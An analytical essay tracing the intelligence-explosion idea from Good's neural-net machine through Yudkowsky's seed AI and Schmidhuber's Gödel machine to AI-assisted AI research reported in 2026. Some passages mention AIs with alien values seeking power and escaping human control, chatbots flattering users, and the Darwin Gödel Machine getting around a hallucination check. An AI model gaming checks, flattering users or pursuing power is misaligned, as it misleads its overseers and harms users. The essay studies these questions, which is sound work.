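Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, rejected the idea that a seed AI would need only "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He expected it to begin below the human level but still to need a huge amount of original programming. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he planned an open-source core that a whole industry would build on. In a later note, he said that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to build one with fewer resources.

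In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky went further and accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain intelligence. He thought that human intelligence depends on many specialised processes that need one another, like organs in a body, which cannot function without a heart. He pointed out that the human cortex has 52 distinct areas in each hemisphere, and he insisted that a primitive AI would not be simple. The first working version might be "a complete but imbecilic mind", with crude forms of all the necessary parts.

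Yudkowsky gave neural nets as one of his examples of physics envy. Early enthusiasts had boasted that their nets used the same parallel architecture as the human brain, and he replied that they should at most have claimed an earthworm's. This criticism applies only partly to Good. He did not think parallel working was enough by itself, and he added a central control, senses, limbs and an ordinary computer. But he hoped that assemblies and subassemblies would account for recall, meaning and abstraction alike, and he did little to divide his sheet of neurons into specialised areas.

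The size of the human genome is a better argument for compactness. Yudkowsky noted that 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a brain that can reason. Storing Good's net after its education would take about 1.5 terabytes, or 2,000 times as much, if each of its five trillion connections had one of five possible strengths. But before its education the net might have quite a short description, because a designer could generate the connections from a pseudo-random rule, as Good suggested. Good's machine could therefore start from a shorter specification than a seed AI, whose programmers have to write every major process.

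A seed AI might also need a lot of hardware. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) thought that a crude version might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, but that a well-written one might match a person with a tenth of the brain's power. Four years later, he conceded that the brain still had far more raw power than any supercomputer, if each signal at a synapse counts as one operation. His figures of 100 trillion synapses, each carrying 200 signals per second, give 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. He hoped an AI could make up some of the difference by running simple steps one after another at great speed. Good had considered the same possibility and doubted that speed alone would be enough.

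### How it would read and change its code

A seed AI needs a model of itself before it can usefully change itself. Yudkowsky's example is an AI called Aisa, which has many rules of thumb for solving problems. It notices when it uses a rule, learns to predict the result, and then gives the rule more computing power in situations where it works. This is close to Good's learning of type II, since Aisa adjusts how it uses its parts but has not yet rewritten any of them.

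Yudkowsky divided the understanding of code into four stages:

1. The AI can make code run faster without changing the method, as an optimizing compiler does.
2. It understands what simple pieces of code are for. A stack, for example, is a list from which a program always removes the newest item first. A programmer can build one in several ways, and the AI would see what they have in common.
3. It can connect a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, with a particular method. It can then invent other methods and test them.
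4. It understands how all its parts together produce intelligence, so it can invent a new kind of process and fit it into the rest.

He thought even the second stage was beyond the AI of 2002. He also warned that an AI at the third or fourth stage might invent many new methods but none better than those of its programmers.

In the early stages, the AI would work only on small parts of itself, with simple measures of success supplied by the programmers, who would make nearly all the important improvements themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that using an AI's intelligence to help build the AI poses a chicken-and-egg problem. He answered that the AI must first have some general intelligence, which people have to create in the ordinary way. Seed AI was never meant to avoid that work, and he wrote that nobody could rely on growth from "an unintelligent core".

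Yudkowsky expected an AI to have one large advantage as a programmer. People can see at a glance how objects fit together, but they have no such sense for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who produces a picture one dot at a time. He proposed giving the AI a "codic modality", which would let it perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive shapes. It might then write better programs than people while it was still less intelligent than they are in general.

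The proposal is attractive, but it leaves much of the difficulty to whoever designs the new sense. Human vision took a long time to evolve, and Yudkowsky described only in general terms what a sense for code would do.

Rewriting itself would be much harder for Good's machine. Its abilities would be stored in trillions of synapse strengths, none of which means much alone. In 1998, Yudkowsky considered the similar case of being able to reprogram his own neurons. He did not know whether he could improve himself without limit, and he expected to cripple himself by accident first. Unlike Yudkowsky's brain, Good's machine would have a fast computer attached, but the computer could not identify which connections to change unless somebody had worked out what they did.

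### Why the gains should compound

Yudkowsky called human culture a weakly self-improving process. Each discovery makes others easier, so knowledge accumulates faster and faster, but the brains that make the discoveries stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, the improvements also change the system that makes them. For instance, a seed AI that finds a better way to search its memory could use the new method when looking for its next improvement.

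The size of this effect depends on how much of the program the AI can improve. Suppose the programmers make it 10 percent more capable, and it can then improve every part it has learned to work on by 10 percent. If those parts account for a twentieth of its ability, its overall ability rises by another 0.5 percent. That gain leads to a smaller one, and so on, for a total of about 10.5 percent. If the AI can work on half of itself, each gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, and the total is about 20 percent. If it can work on everything, each gain is as large as the one before, and the growth doesn't stop.

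This is why Yudkowsky expected little from self-improvement at first and a great deal later. The example also assumes that a more capable AI can always find proportionally more improvements, which is the premise missing from Good's argument. An AI that can read its own code has more places to look for improvements, but there may not be enough improvements to find.

In his 1998 analysis, Yudkowsky described an AI's intelligence as the result of its power, meaning the amount of hardware it has, and its efficiency, meaning how well its code uses that hardware. Hardware improves slowly, so in the short run the AI has to become more intelligent by making its code more efficient. It reaches a bottleneck when a gain in intelligence yields too little extra efficiency to keep the process going. He thought the worst bottleneck would come before the AI understood its own architecture, the way its parts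 fit together. Until then, it could tune its existing abilities but not add new ones.

After that bottleneck, inefficient code could become an advantage. If an AI needed the power of a hundred brains to do the work of one, and then learned to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, its old abilities would take up only 1 percent of the machine, leaving 99 percent for other uses. Yudkowsky called the whole analysis a series of educated guesses and allowed that an AI might stay at about the human level for years, ten at most.

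Some self-improving programs stop improving almost at once. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gave the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on its own code. It might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, for a total gain of about 24 percent. Soon after that it would find nothing more to change, because getting faster doesn't make it any better at finding improvements.

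A closer precedent was Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It had rules of thumb for making discoveries, and it could apply them to one another to produce new ones. It achieved promising results in game-playing and circuit design. In 1999, Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. But in 1998 he had noted that Eurisko could not program itself to work in new domains, and he took this as evidence of an architectural bottleneck.

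Seed AI could also improve through added hardware, and Yudkowsky listed the ability to absorb it among an AI's advantages over people. An AI project that produced an important result might attract enough money to give the AI hundreds of times as much computing power. Good similarly remarked that a machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment, so the two designs are more alike in this respect than their usual descriptions suggest.

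### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber devised the strictest form of self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. A set of axioms describes its hardware, its code, what it knows of its environment, and its goal. The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a certain change now would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The machine may rewrite any part of itself this way, including the proof searcher.

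Before a Gödel machine makes a change, it must prove a theorem that making the change now is better than searching further. If a much better change were likely to turn up soon, waiting might be the better choice, and the theorem would then be false. A machine that makes a change has therefore proved, given its axioms, that it has no reason to wait for a better one.

These guarantees hold only if the axioms are accurate, which is hard to arrange for a machine that acts in the real world. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine may have to pass over changes that would help. The search may also take far too long. An alphabet of ten symbols gives 10³⁰ strings of 30 symbols. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years, and a useful proof would probably be much longer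 than 30 symbols. A good searcher would not try every string, but Yampolskiy concluded that methods of this kind are not feasible in practice.

He contrasted them with systems that have enough scientific knowledge to design and test their own replacements. Seed AI is one of these systems. It would try a change, measure the result and keep what works, as a human engineer does. Yampolskiy also reported that the researchers Nivel and Thórisson considered experimentation the only workable way for a program to reprogram itself.

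Proof mattered a great deal to writers on AI risk because it can give more assurance than testing. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an AI that has to make a million changes to its code without a single disastrous one. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the risk from each change would have to be below about one in 100 million, which ordinary testing could hardly establish. They treated the Gödel machine as a toy system that theorists might gradually extend to more realistic cases.

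LessWrong's entry describes the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification for a seed AI. That description fits the self-rewriting in Yudkowsky's design but not the rest of it. He thought a seed AI had to begin with a working mind, however crude, whereas a Gödel machine can begin with a very simple problem-solver and no general intelligence, so the word "compact" suits it much better.

### What later writers credited to Good

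Yudkowsky did not credit Good with the idea of seed AI when he developed it. The 2002 paper's bibliography is several pages long and omits Good. When Yudkowsky listed people who had speculated about machines surpassing humans, he named Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil, Douglas Hofstadter and Stephen Hawking.

Good's name appears a few years later, in Yudkowsky's (2007) *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book published in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, gave recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason, and cited Good's 1965 essay for it. In the next sentence, he described an AI that gets better at writing "the internal cognitive functions of an AI" and so can rewrite its own. Because the citation comes before this description, it strictly supports only the general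 idea, but a reader who had not seen Good's essay would probably assume that the rewriting came from it too.

Yudkowsky and colleagues were more direct in their 2010 paper. Their abstract begins by saying that Good proposed machines "smart enough to make themselves smarter", which would then notice further opportunities for improvement. Good's remark about new equipment gives this some support, but he used the term "intelligence explosion" for machines designing better machines. The paper also presents AI as mainly a software problem, whereas Good devoted much of his attention to hardware.

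Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, came closer to the original. It summarizes Good's thesis as the claim that a machine could build "a smarter version of itself", which could build a still smarter one. This describes a succession of machines, as Good did, but it also implies that each machine resembles the last, since a version of a machine presumably resembles it. Good declined to guess what principles later machines would use. Yudkowsky quoted Good's paragraph on the first page, so readers could compare the two. He also counted larger brains, faster computers and better algorithms among the possible improvements.

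Other writers credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion without specifying the kind of machine. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, traced the idea to Good's 1959 lecture. Muehlhauser and Helm cited three of Good's works for the phrase "intelligence explosion", although their sentence also described the AI as self-improving. A Gizmodo article called Good's famous paragraph "a simple and elegant proof", although the argument is missing a premise.

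Yampolskiy quoted Turing's 1950 proposal for a childlike machine and wrote that Good, Minsky and John von Neumann had "echoed" this approach. As evidence he cited Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, which does not mention children or education. But the claim fits the rest of Good's essay, which includes plans for educating the machine. Apparently without intending to, Yampolskiy came closer than the other writers to describing Good's actual design.

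None of the writers on seed AI credited Good with designing one. The closest claim is in an unsigned summary on the website *Book Summaries*, which describes Good's main insight as a machine with "access to its own engineering specifications". Good's argument does not require such access, and an anonymous summary is weak evidence of what anyone in the field believed. LessWrong's entry on seed AI does not mention Good. It attributes the term to Yudkowsky, and its other references, as reproduced in GreaterWrong's *Seed AI*, include Lenat and Schmidhuber.

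If there was a mistake, it was therefore to describe Good's explosion as self-improvement. The mistake may seem small, because for software, rewriting itself and building a successor can be almost the same act. The new program can run on the old hardware as soon as it is ready. Yampolskiy suggested that a program that replaces nearly all its code is really creating a different system with the same goals.

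The difference is much larger for Good's machine, because building and educating a new net would take time. Yudkowsky's fastest scenario in 2013 depends on avoiding such delays. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, instead of waiting for new chip factories. Readers who attribute this scenario to Good will credit him with a much faster explosion than his design supports.

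Even Good's remark about equipment does not clearly describe recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy excluded a system that only buys more memory, because this does not make the system better at improving itself. It would have to invent a better kind of memory to qualify. A machine that added more neurons of the same type would also fail his test, but it could pass at the next step if the extra neurons made it better at designing neurons.

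### A closer ancestor

Yampolskiy quoted Good's paragraph beside a 1966 remark by Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that is much closer to seed AI. Minsky predicted that a rapid evolutionary process would begin after people had devised "programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement". The machine would improve "both itself and its model of itself", and he thought this would lead to what people call consciousness, intuition and intelligence.

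Three features of this remark reappear in Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI: the thing that improves is a program, it improves itself, and it works from a model of itself. Good's paragraph has none of these features. Minsky described the goal but not the design, since he did not explain how the program would change its code or what it would contain at the start. He was also less definite than Good about the result, writing only that the world would not be the same.

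Von Neumann's remark, in a book published in 1966 after his death, is closer to Good's. He wrote that automata below a critical size would build automata simpler than themselves, but above that size they could build more complex ones, and the process could become explosive. Good had used the phrase "critical size" in his 1959 lecture, and both men describe improvement passing from one machine to the next.

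Of the early predictions, Minsky's 1966 remark most closely matches seed AI, but the resemblance does not establish that Yudkowsky took the idea from him. The 2002 paper cites an article that Minsky published in 1994, but not the 1966 remark. Yudkowsky did acknowledge the influence of Eurisko, Lenat's working program that modified its own rules, so its link to seed AI is better documented.

### The designs side by side

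Good and Yudkowsky disagreed most about what people have to understand before they build the machine. Good thought builders might copy the brain's structure and let the net acquire abilities that nobody could explain. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to know what each major process was for, partly so that the AI could eventually know it too. A seed AI cannot rewrite itself intelligently if neither it nor anyone else understands how it works. A Gödel machine requires still more understanding, because its designer has to describe the whole system exactly in logic, though the designer need not foresee any of the improvements.

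| | Good's ultraintelligent machine | Yudkowsky's seed AI | Schmidhuber's Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | A very large artificial neural net joined to an ordinary computer | Software on ordinary computers | Software with a formal description of itself and its hardware |
| Source of ability | Reinforcement and teaching, which shape a partly random net | Many specialised processes that programmers design, together with learning | A starting program, then changes that it has proved useful |
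| What improves | Synapse strengths at first, then equipment and the design of later machines | Source code, and hardware when more is available | Any part of the program, including the proof searcher |
| Who improves it | A human teacher and the net's own learning rule, then machines that design their successors | Mostly the programmers at first, then increasingly the AI | The program itself |
| Size and cost | Five billion neurons for a full-sized sheet, or $100 billion for ten billion neurons at Good's price | A large program, on hardware with perhaps a tenth to a hundred times the power of a brain | A short program, but a search too long to be practical |
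| What the designer must understand | The general structure and the right quantities, but not how the net recognises things or represents meanings | The purpose of every major process and how they work together | The whole starting system and its goal, in exact logical terms |

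## What Good's design shows about classical AI-risk theory

Classical AI-risk theory, the writing on dangerous superhuman AI from about 2000 to 2014, took shape before large neural networks dominated the field. Critics now say its warnings rest on a mistaken expectation that such an AI would be a hand-written program. Good's essay is useful for testing this criticism because it contains both the argument for an intelligence explosion that later became part of the theory and a neural net, which had no central place in seed AI.

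### Whether the theorists missed neural networks

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) compared the book with the blog posts Yudkowsky wrote around 2008. She pointed out that those posts describe hand-coded AIs, each with its own specially designed architecture, and that Yudkowsky was highly sceptical of neural networks for years. She added that mainstream researchers also saw little potential in deep learning (training networks with many layers) and that Yudkowsky has since admitted his mistake.

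Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a December 2008 post, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", which was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The post opens with a conversation between Yudkowsky and a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. When the man asks whether he is using them, Yudkowsky answers, "I think emphatically not." The man then suggests copying the brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky replies that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you understand about flight is that birds somehow do it. He argues that a designer needs the concept of lift, which explains how something can fly without being exactly like a bird.

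He went on to list five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Run the most advanced neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain.
2. Wait for the internet to become complex enough for intelligence to emerge.
3. Program a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer.
4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Evolve an AI with an enormous amount of computing power.

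Yudkowsky accepted that duplicating a brain and evolving an AI would both work with enough time and resources. He did not say the same about running neural networks on a powerful computer, which is the closest of the five to what happened.

Good had two objections to building a mind that nobody understands. The first was that without insight the work would be slow and the hopes of success unjustified. Deep learning has largely refuted this, since researchers have built very capable networks without a theory of how they work. The second was that someone who succeeded this way could not predict a good outcome, and the success of neural networks does not answer that objection. Good did consider neural networks, but he advised against them and badly underestimated how far they would go.

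Hanson replied that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that mastering them means mastering the details. He expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating content, with architecture playing a minor part. Large language models fit this view better than Yudkowsky's in at least one respect, because they learn an enormous amount of detail from text.

Good would have agreed with much of what the man in the conversation said, since his 1959 lecture had proposed copying the brain's structure without understanding it. Yudkowsky also mocked an acquaintance who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars, calling the sum a "big rock" to throw at the problem. Good's estimate of a hundred billion dollars for ten billion artificial neurons is open to the same criticism. But Good did not think money would be enough, because designers also had to work out which features of the brain matter.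 They would be looking for something like the concept of lift, though Good was willing to start building before he had found it.

If classical theory includes Good, Collier's criticism therefore does not hold for the theory as a whole, because the theory began with a neural net and the critics are wrong about its founder. If classical theory means only the writers of 2000 to 2014, the criticism is largely right about the most influential of them.

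The narrower definition is fairer. Those writers adopted Good's argument about the explosion but not his design, so they can hardly claim credit for it now. Good also wrote only a few sentences about danger, and he wanted people to build the machine soon. But even under the narrower definition, "hand-written programs" is too simple, because Hanson and Carl Shulman both discussed emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers, in the 2008 debate.

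### The reply that the architecture never mattered

Collier expected Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on a particular architecture. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on one either, since he defined the machine only by what it can do.

Collier responded by asking why the book then says so much about one architecture. A whole chapter explains that developers grow modern AIs by training them instead of crafting them like ordinary programs. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to expect AIs to have strange values that nobody can control. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he still assumed that programmers would craft AIs. His reason then was that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. Collier argued that if this reason is sufficient,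 how people built the earlier system makes no difference.

Two arguments can both support the same conclusion, but each needs its own evidence, and the success of neural networks supports only the newer one. Collier also thought that training might count against the conclusion, because the most advanced networks learn human ways of thinking from text that people wrote. When chatbots have harmed people, the cause has usually been easy to understand. For example, flattery keeps users engaged and makes money for the company.

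Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object more broadly that the book relies on theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. An argument that applies to every architecture is especially open to this objection, because experiments on any one architecture can do little to confirm or refute it.

The newer argument would apply naturally to Good's machine because its designers could not write an aim directly into trillions of synapses, though Good never drew this conclusion.

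Max Harms, who works on AI alignment, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, arguing that its central points do not need an intelligence explosion. Without one, he wrote, AIs would still have alien values and a reason to seek power, and people would still have only one chance to get a superintelligence right. He noted that the book's story deliberately features an AI that cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control.

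In a comment under Harms's essay, Collier conceded that she had put too much weight on the explosion. She still thought the book's argument needs a sharp break between the dangerous AI and earlier ones, because otherwise people could learn from the earlier ones how to control it. She would have accepted the weaker conclusion that the risk of extinction is unacceptably high, but she rejected the book's claim that no present plan can work.

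### Whether the explosion needs self-rewriting code

Another criticism, made in the LessWrong post *Is Recursive Self Improvement Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?*, is that classical theorists did expect self-rewriting programs, and that the explosion is much less likely without them. A neural network's abilities lie in its weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections. Training finds these weights by a kind of search, so they aren't divided into parts with clear purposes, as a well-written program is. An AI would therefore find it hard to read its own weights and correct a flaw in them. It could train a better successor, but that would take a great deal of money and computing power. The post concludes that people should expect a slower and less dramatic takeoff.

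Some commenters disagreed with the post. They thought a network's source code is the program that trains it, and the weights are more like the compiled version that a computer runs. On this view, an AI that improved the training program would be rewriting its source code in the relevant sense.

Another commenter accepted this but doubted that it would be fast. He estimated that finding a good design would take several thousand serious trials at a cost of at least $2 million each, which comes to at least $6 billion for three thousand trials.

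This objection concerns speed, so it doesn't affect Good's main argument, in which one machine designs the next. A network that trains its successor fits his description, and he never said how long each generation would take. The objection is a bigger problem for the fastest seed AI scenarios, which depend on changes that take effect almost at once.

Even Yudkowsky did not rest his whole case for a sudden takeoff on self-rewriting. In another post from the 2008 debate, he reduced the case to three slogans and thought any one of them might be enough. The first concerns what happens to the growth of computing power "if computers are doing the research". The second is that small improvements in design can bring large gains in ability, which he inferred from the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains. The third is that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, and here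 he asked the reader to imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much power. Good's machine could gain power in this third way by acquiring new equipment, without reading any code.

A different objection is that a capable AI might refuse to improve itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved AI would threaten the original just as a superhuman AI threatens people, so most AIs that could improve themselves would have good reasons not to. Salib accepts that people could build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AIs, but thinks that self-improvement adds substantially to the risk in most accounts.

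Good's solution to a similar problem was for the machine to improve itself gradually instead of building a successor. This would answer Salib's argument only if the machine could reliably predict that its improved version would keep the same goals. Good did not consider whether new equipment might change the machine's goals.

### How AI now helps to build AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses the term similarly, for AI research that needs no human intervention. Writers on seed AI had made the term familiar, but both definitions are closer to Good's succession of machines than to a program that edits itself. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's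 Jack Clark, who imagined each new version of the company's model Claude being "built by the version before it".

Anthropic said that AI had not yet reached this point but reported rapid progress on parts of the work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

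Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. In one test, it receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic added that these figures depend on how inefficient the original code is, so nobody should expect real training to speed up by the same amount.

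In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, costing about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

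*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research organisation Epoch AI, which asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The two projects measured different things, but together suggest that success on one research problem is a poor guide to success on another.

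AI is weakest at deciding what to work on. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, and asked Claude models, including Mythos Preview, what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

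These remaining human tasks limit the whole process. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck. Google's figures show a similar limit. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of the field on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that AI writes over 75 percent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 percent of proposed changes involve very little human interaction.

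OpenAI now scores its models on this kind of work. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), another survey on Huxiu, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent on the company's index of self-improvement, against 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The tasks include repairing research systems, improving training methods and running experiments. OpenAI has not published the full tasks or their weighting, so the score should not be read as the percentage of progress toward an intelligence explosion.

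AI also improves the equipment. OpenAI reported gains of up to about 14 percent in a chip design, on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. *Self-Improvement and Recursive Enhancement*, an online reference page, credits Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve with a 23 percent speedup of core routines used to train its Gemini models. Such gains make each new generation cheaper or quicker to train, which matters in Good's argument because every machine must produce and educate the next.

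Other systems are closer to seed AI because they rewrite their own agent code, the program that gives a language model its tools, memory and instructions. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, tries changes and tests them, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help. Testing makes the newer system practical but less reliable. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), also on Huxiu, reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine found a way around a check for hallucinations, or invented information.

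A later system, ELITE, raised its score on the programming test SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 percent without changing the underlying model. In another system, AIDE², one agent rewrote another agent's code for eight days without supervision and found seven successive improvements. The rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had worked on for two years. But nobody has shown that it is better than the original at making the next improvement, and people still set the goals and tests for such systems.

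A few experiments go further and let a network edit its own weights. In one, a network with 27 billion weights improved by 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, with gains in eight successive rounds. It also repaired a damaged copy, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7 to 70 percent. The method either had no effect on smaller models or made them worse. This is the kind of self-rewriting that the LessWrong post considered so hard, so nobody can now rule it out for neural networks. It is still far from the general ability Yudkowsky had in mind.

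| What AI now does | Closest older idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Writes training code and runs experiments for the next model | Good's machine that designs its successor | People still choose the direction and judge the results |
| Helps to design chips | Good's machine that acquires new equipment | Engineers still have to check the designs |
| Rewrites its own tools, memory and instructions | Seed AI | The underlying network stays the same |
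| Edits its own weights | Seed AI, applied to a neural net | It works only in a few experiments |

AI companies rely most on the work in the first row, so practice has so far followed Good more closely than Yudkowsky. But an explosion by either route would require reliably accelerating self-improvement. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds that no study has yet established this, although some systems have become better at improving themselves in limited settings.

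### Whether Good foresaw deep learning

Good foresaw deep learning only in part, since his design resembles large language models in some ways but not others. He proposed a vast neural net that would learn language from experience, at a time when most researchers were writing programs.

| Feature | Good's design | Large language models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ability | Connections that change with experience | Weights that change during training | Yes |
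| Language | The machine must handle ordinary language with ease | Language is central | Yes |
| Attached computer | An ordinary computer does the formal work | Models write and run programs | Yes |
| Cost | Very high | Very high | Yes |
| Design and size | More components can make up for less ingenuity | Larger networks and more training bring large gains | Yes |
| Hardware | Physical neurons working in parallel, perhaps linked by radio | Parallel chips that simulate neurons | Partly |
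| Teaching | A human teacher, rewards and a robot body | Mostly text, followed by rewards | Partly |
| Learning rule | Each synapse responds to its own recent use | Backpropagation | No |
| How it holds a thought | Cell assemblies and subassemblies | Lists of numbers passed from layer to layer | No |
| Keeping activity in bounds | A central control | Rescaling within each layer | No |

Good deserves less credit for some of the matches than for others. He took learned connections from Hebb and Rosenblatt, and anyone who wanted to imitate a brain would have expected the machine to be parallel and expensive. The attached computer is a more impressive match, since language models now use one whenever they write a program to carry out a calculation.

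The most important difference is the learning rule. Backpropagation works backwards from a network's error to find how each weight contributed to it. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two connections in a row, with weights of 0.5 and 2. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, but it should have been 2. A small increase in the first weight reduces the squared error four times as fast as the same increase in the second, because the second connection doubles the first's output, while the signal reaching the second is only 0.5. Backpropagation might therefore raise the first weight by 0.4 and the second by 0.1. The new output is 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89, which is much closer to 2.

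If the correct output had been 0.5, the same method would have lowered both weights. Under Good's rule, each synapse would have the same small chance of growing stronger whichever output was correct, so nothing in his net would identify which connections had caused a mistake.

Good also did not expect a machine to learn mainly from text. He put a lifetime's learning at ten million statements, or about 100 million words at ten words each. A network trained on a trillion words gets 10,000 times as many, far more than any teacher could supply. Nobody has to reward each answer, because each prediction is checked against the next word of the text.

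The brain-like parts of the design have fared worst. Modern networks do not need assemblies that tire after half a second or a central control to start the next one. Good's sheet was about 50 neurons thick, but these neurons do not correspond to the layers of a deep network, because signals in his design travel around loops within the sheet. In most language models, signals pass through the layers in order. The 27-billion-weight network that edited itself has about 0.5 percent as many connections as Good's full-sized sheet, which has five trillion. Its abilities support his suspicion that a machine with reliable parts might not need everything the brain has, though it is not ultraintelligent.

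Good's dates were wrong. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. In June 2026, Anthropic still found people better than its models at choosing which problems to pursue, so those models did not meet his definition. His 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years was also wrong.

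A forecast of "more probable than not" can fail even if the reasoning behind it is good. One failure is also weak evidence against the design, since nobody built the sheet of five billion neurons. But Good was too optimistic about the hardware. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and processors got there only around 2000. Deep learning later needed backpropagation, huge datasets and cheap parallel hardware, and only the hardware was part of his plan.
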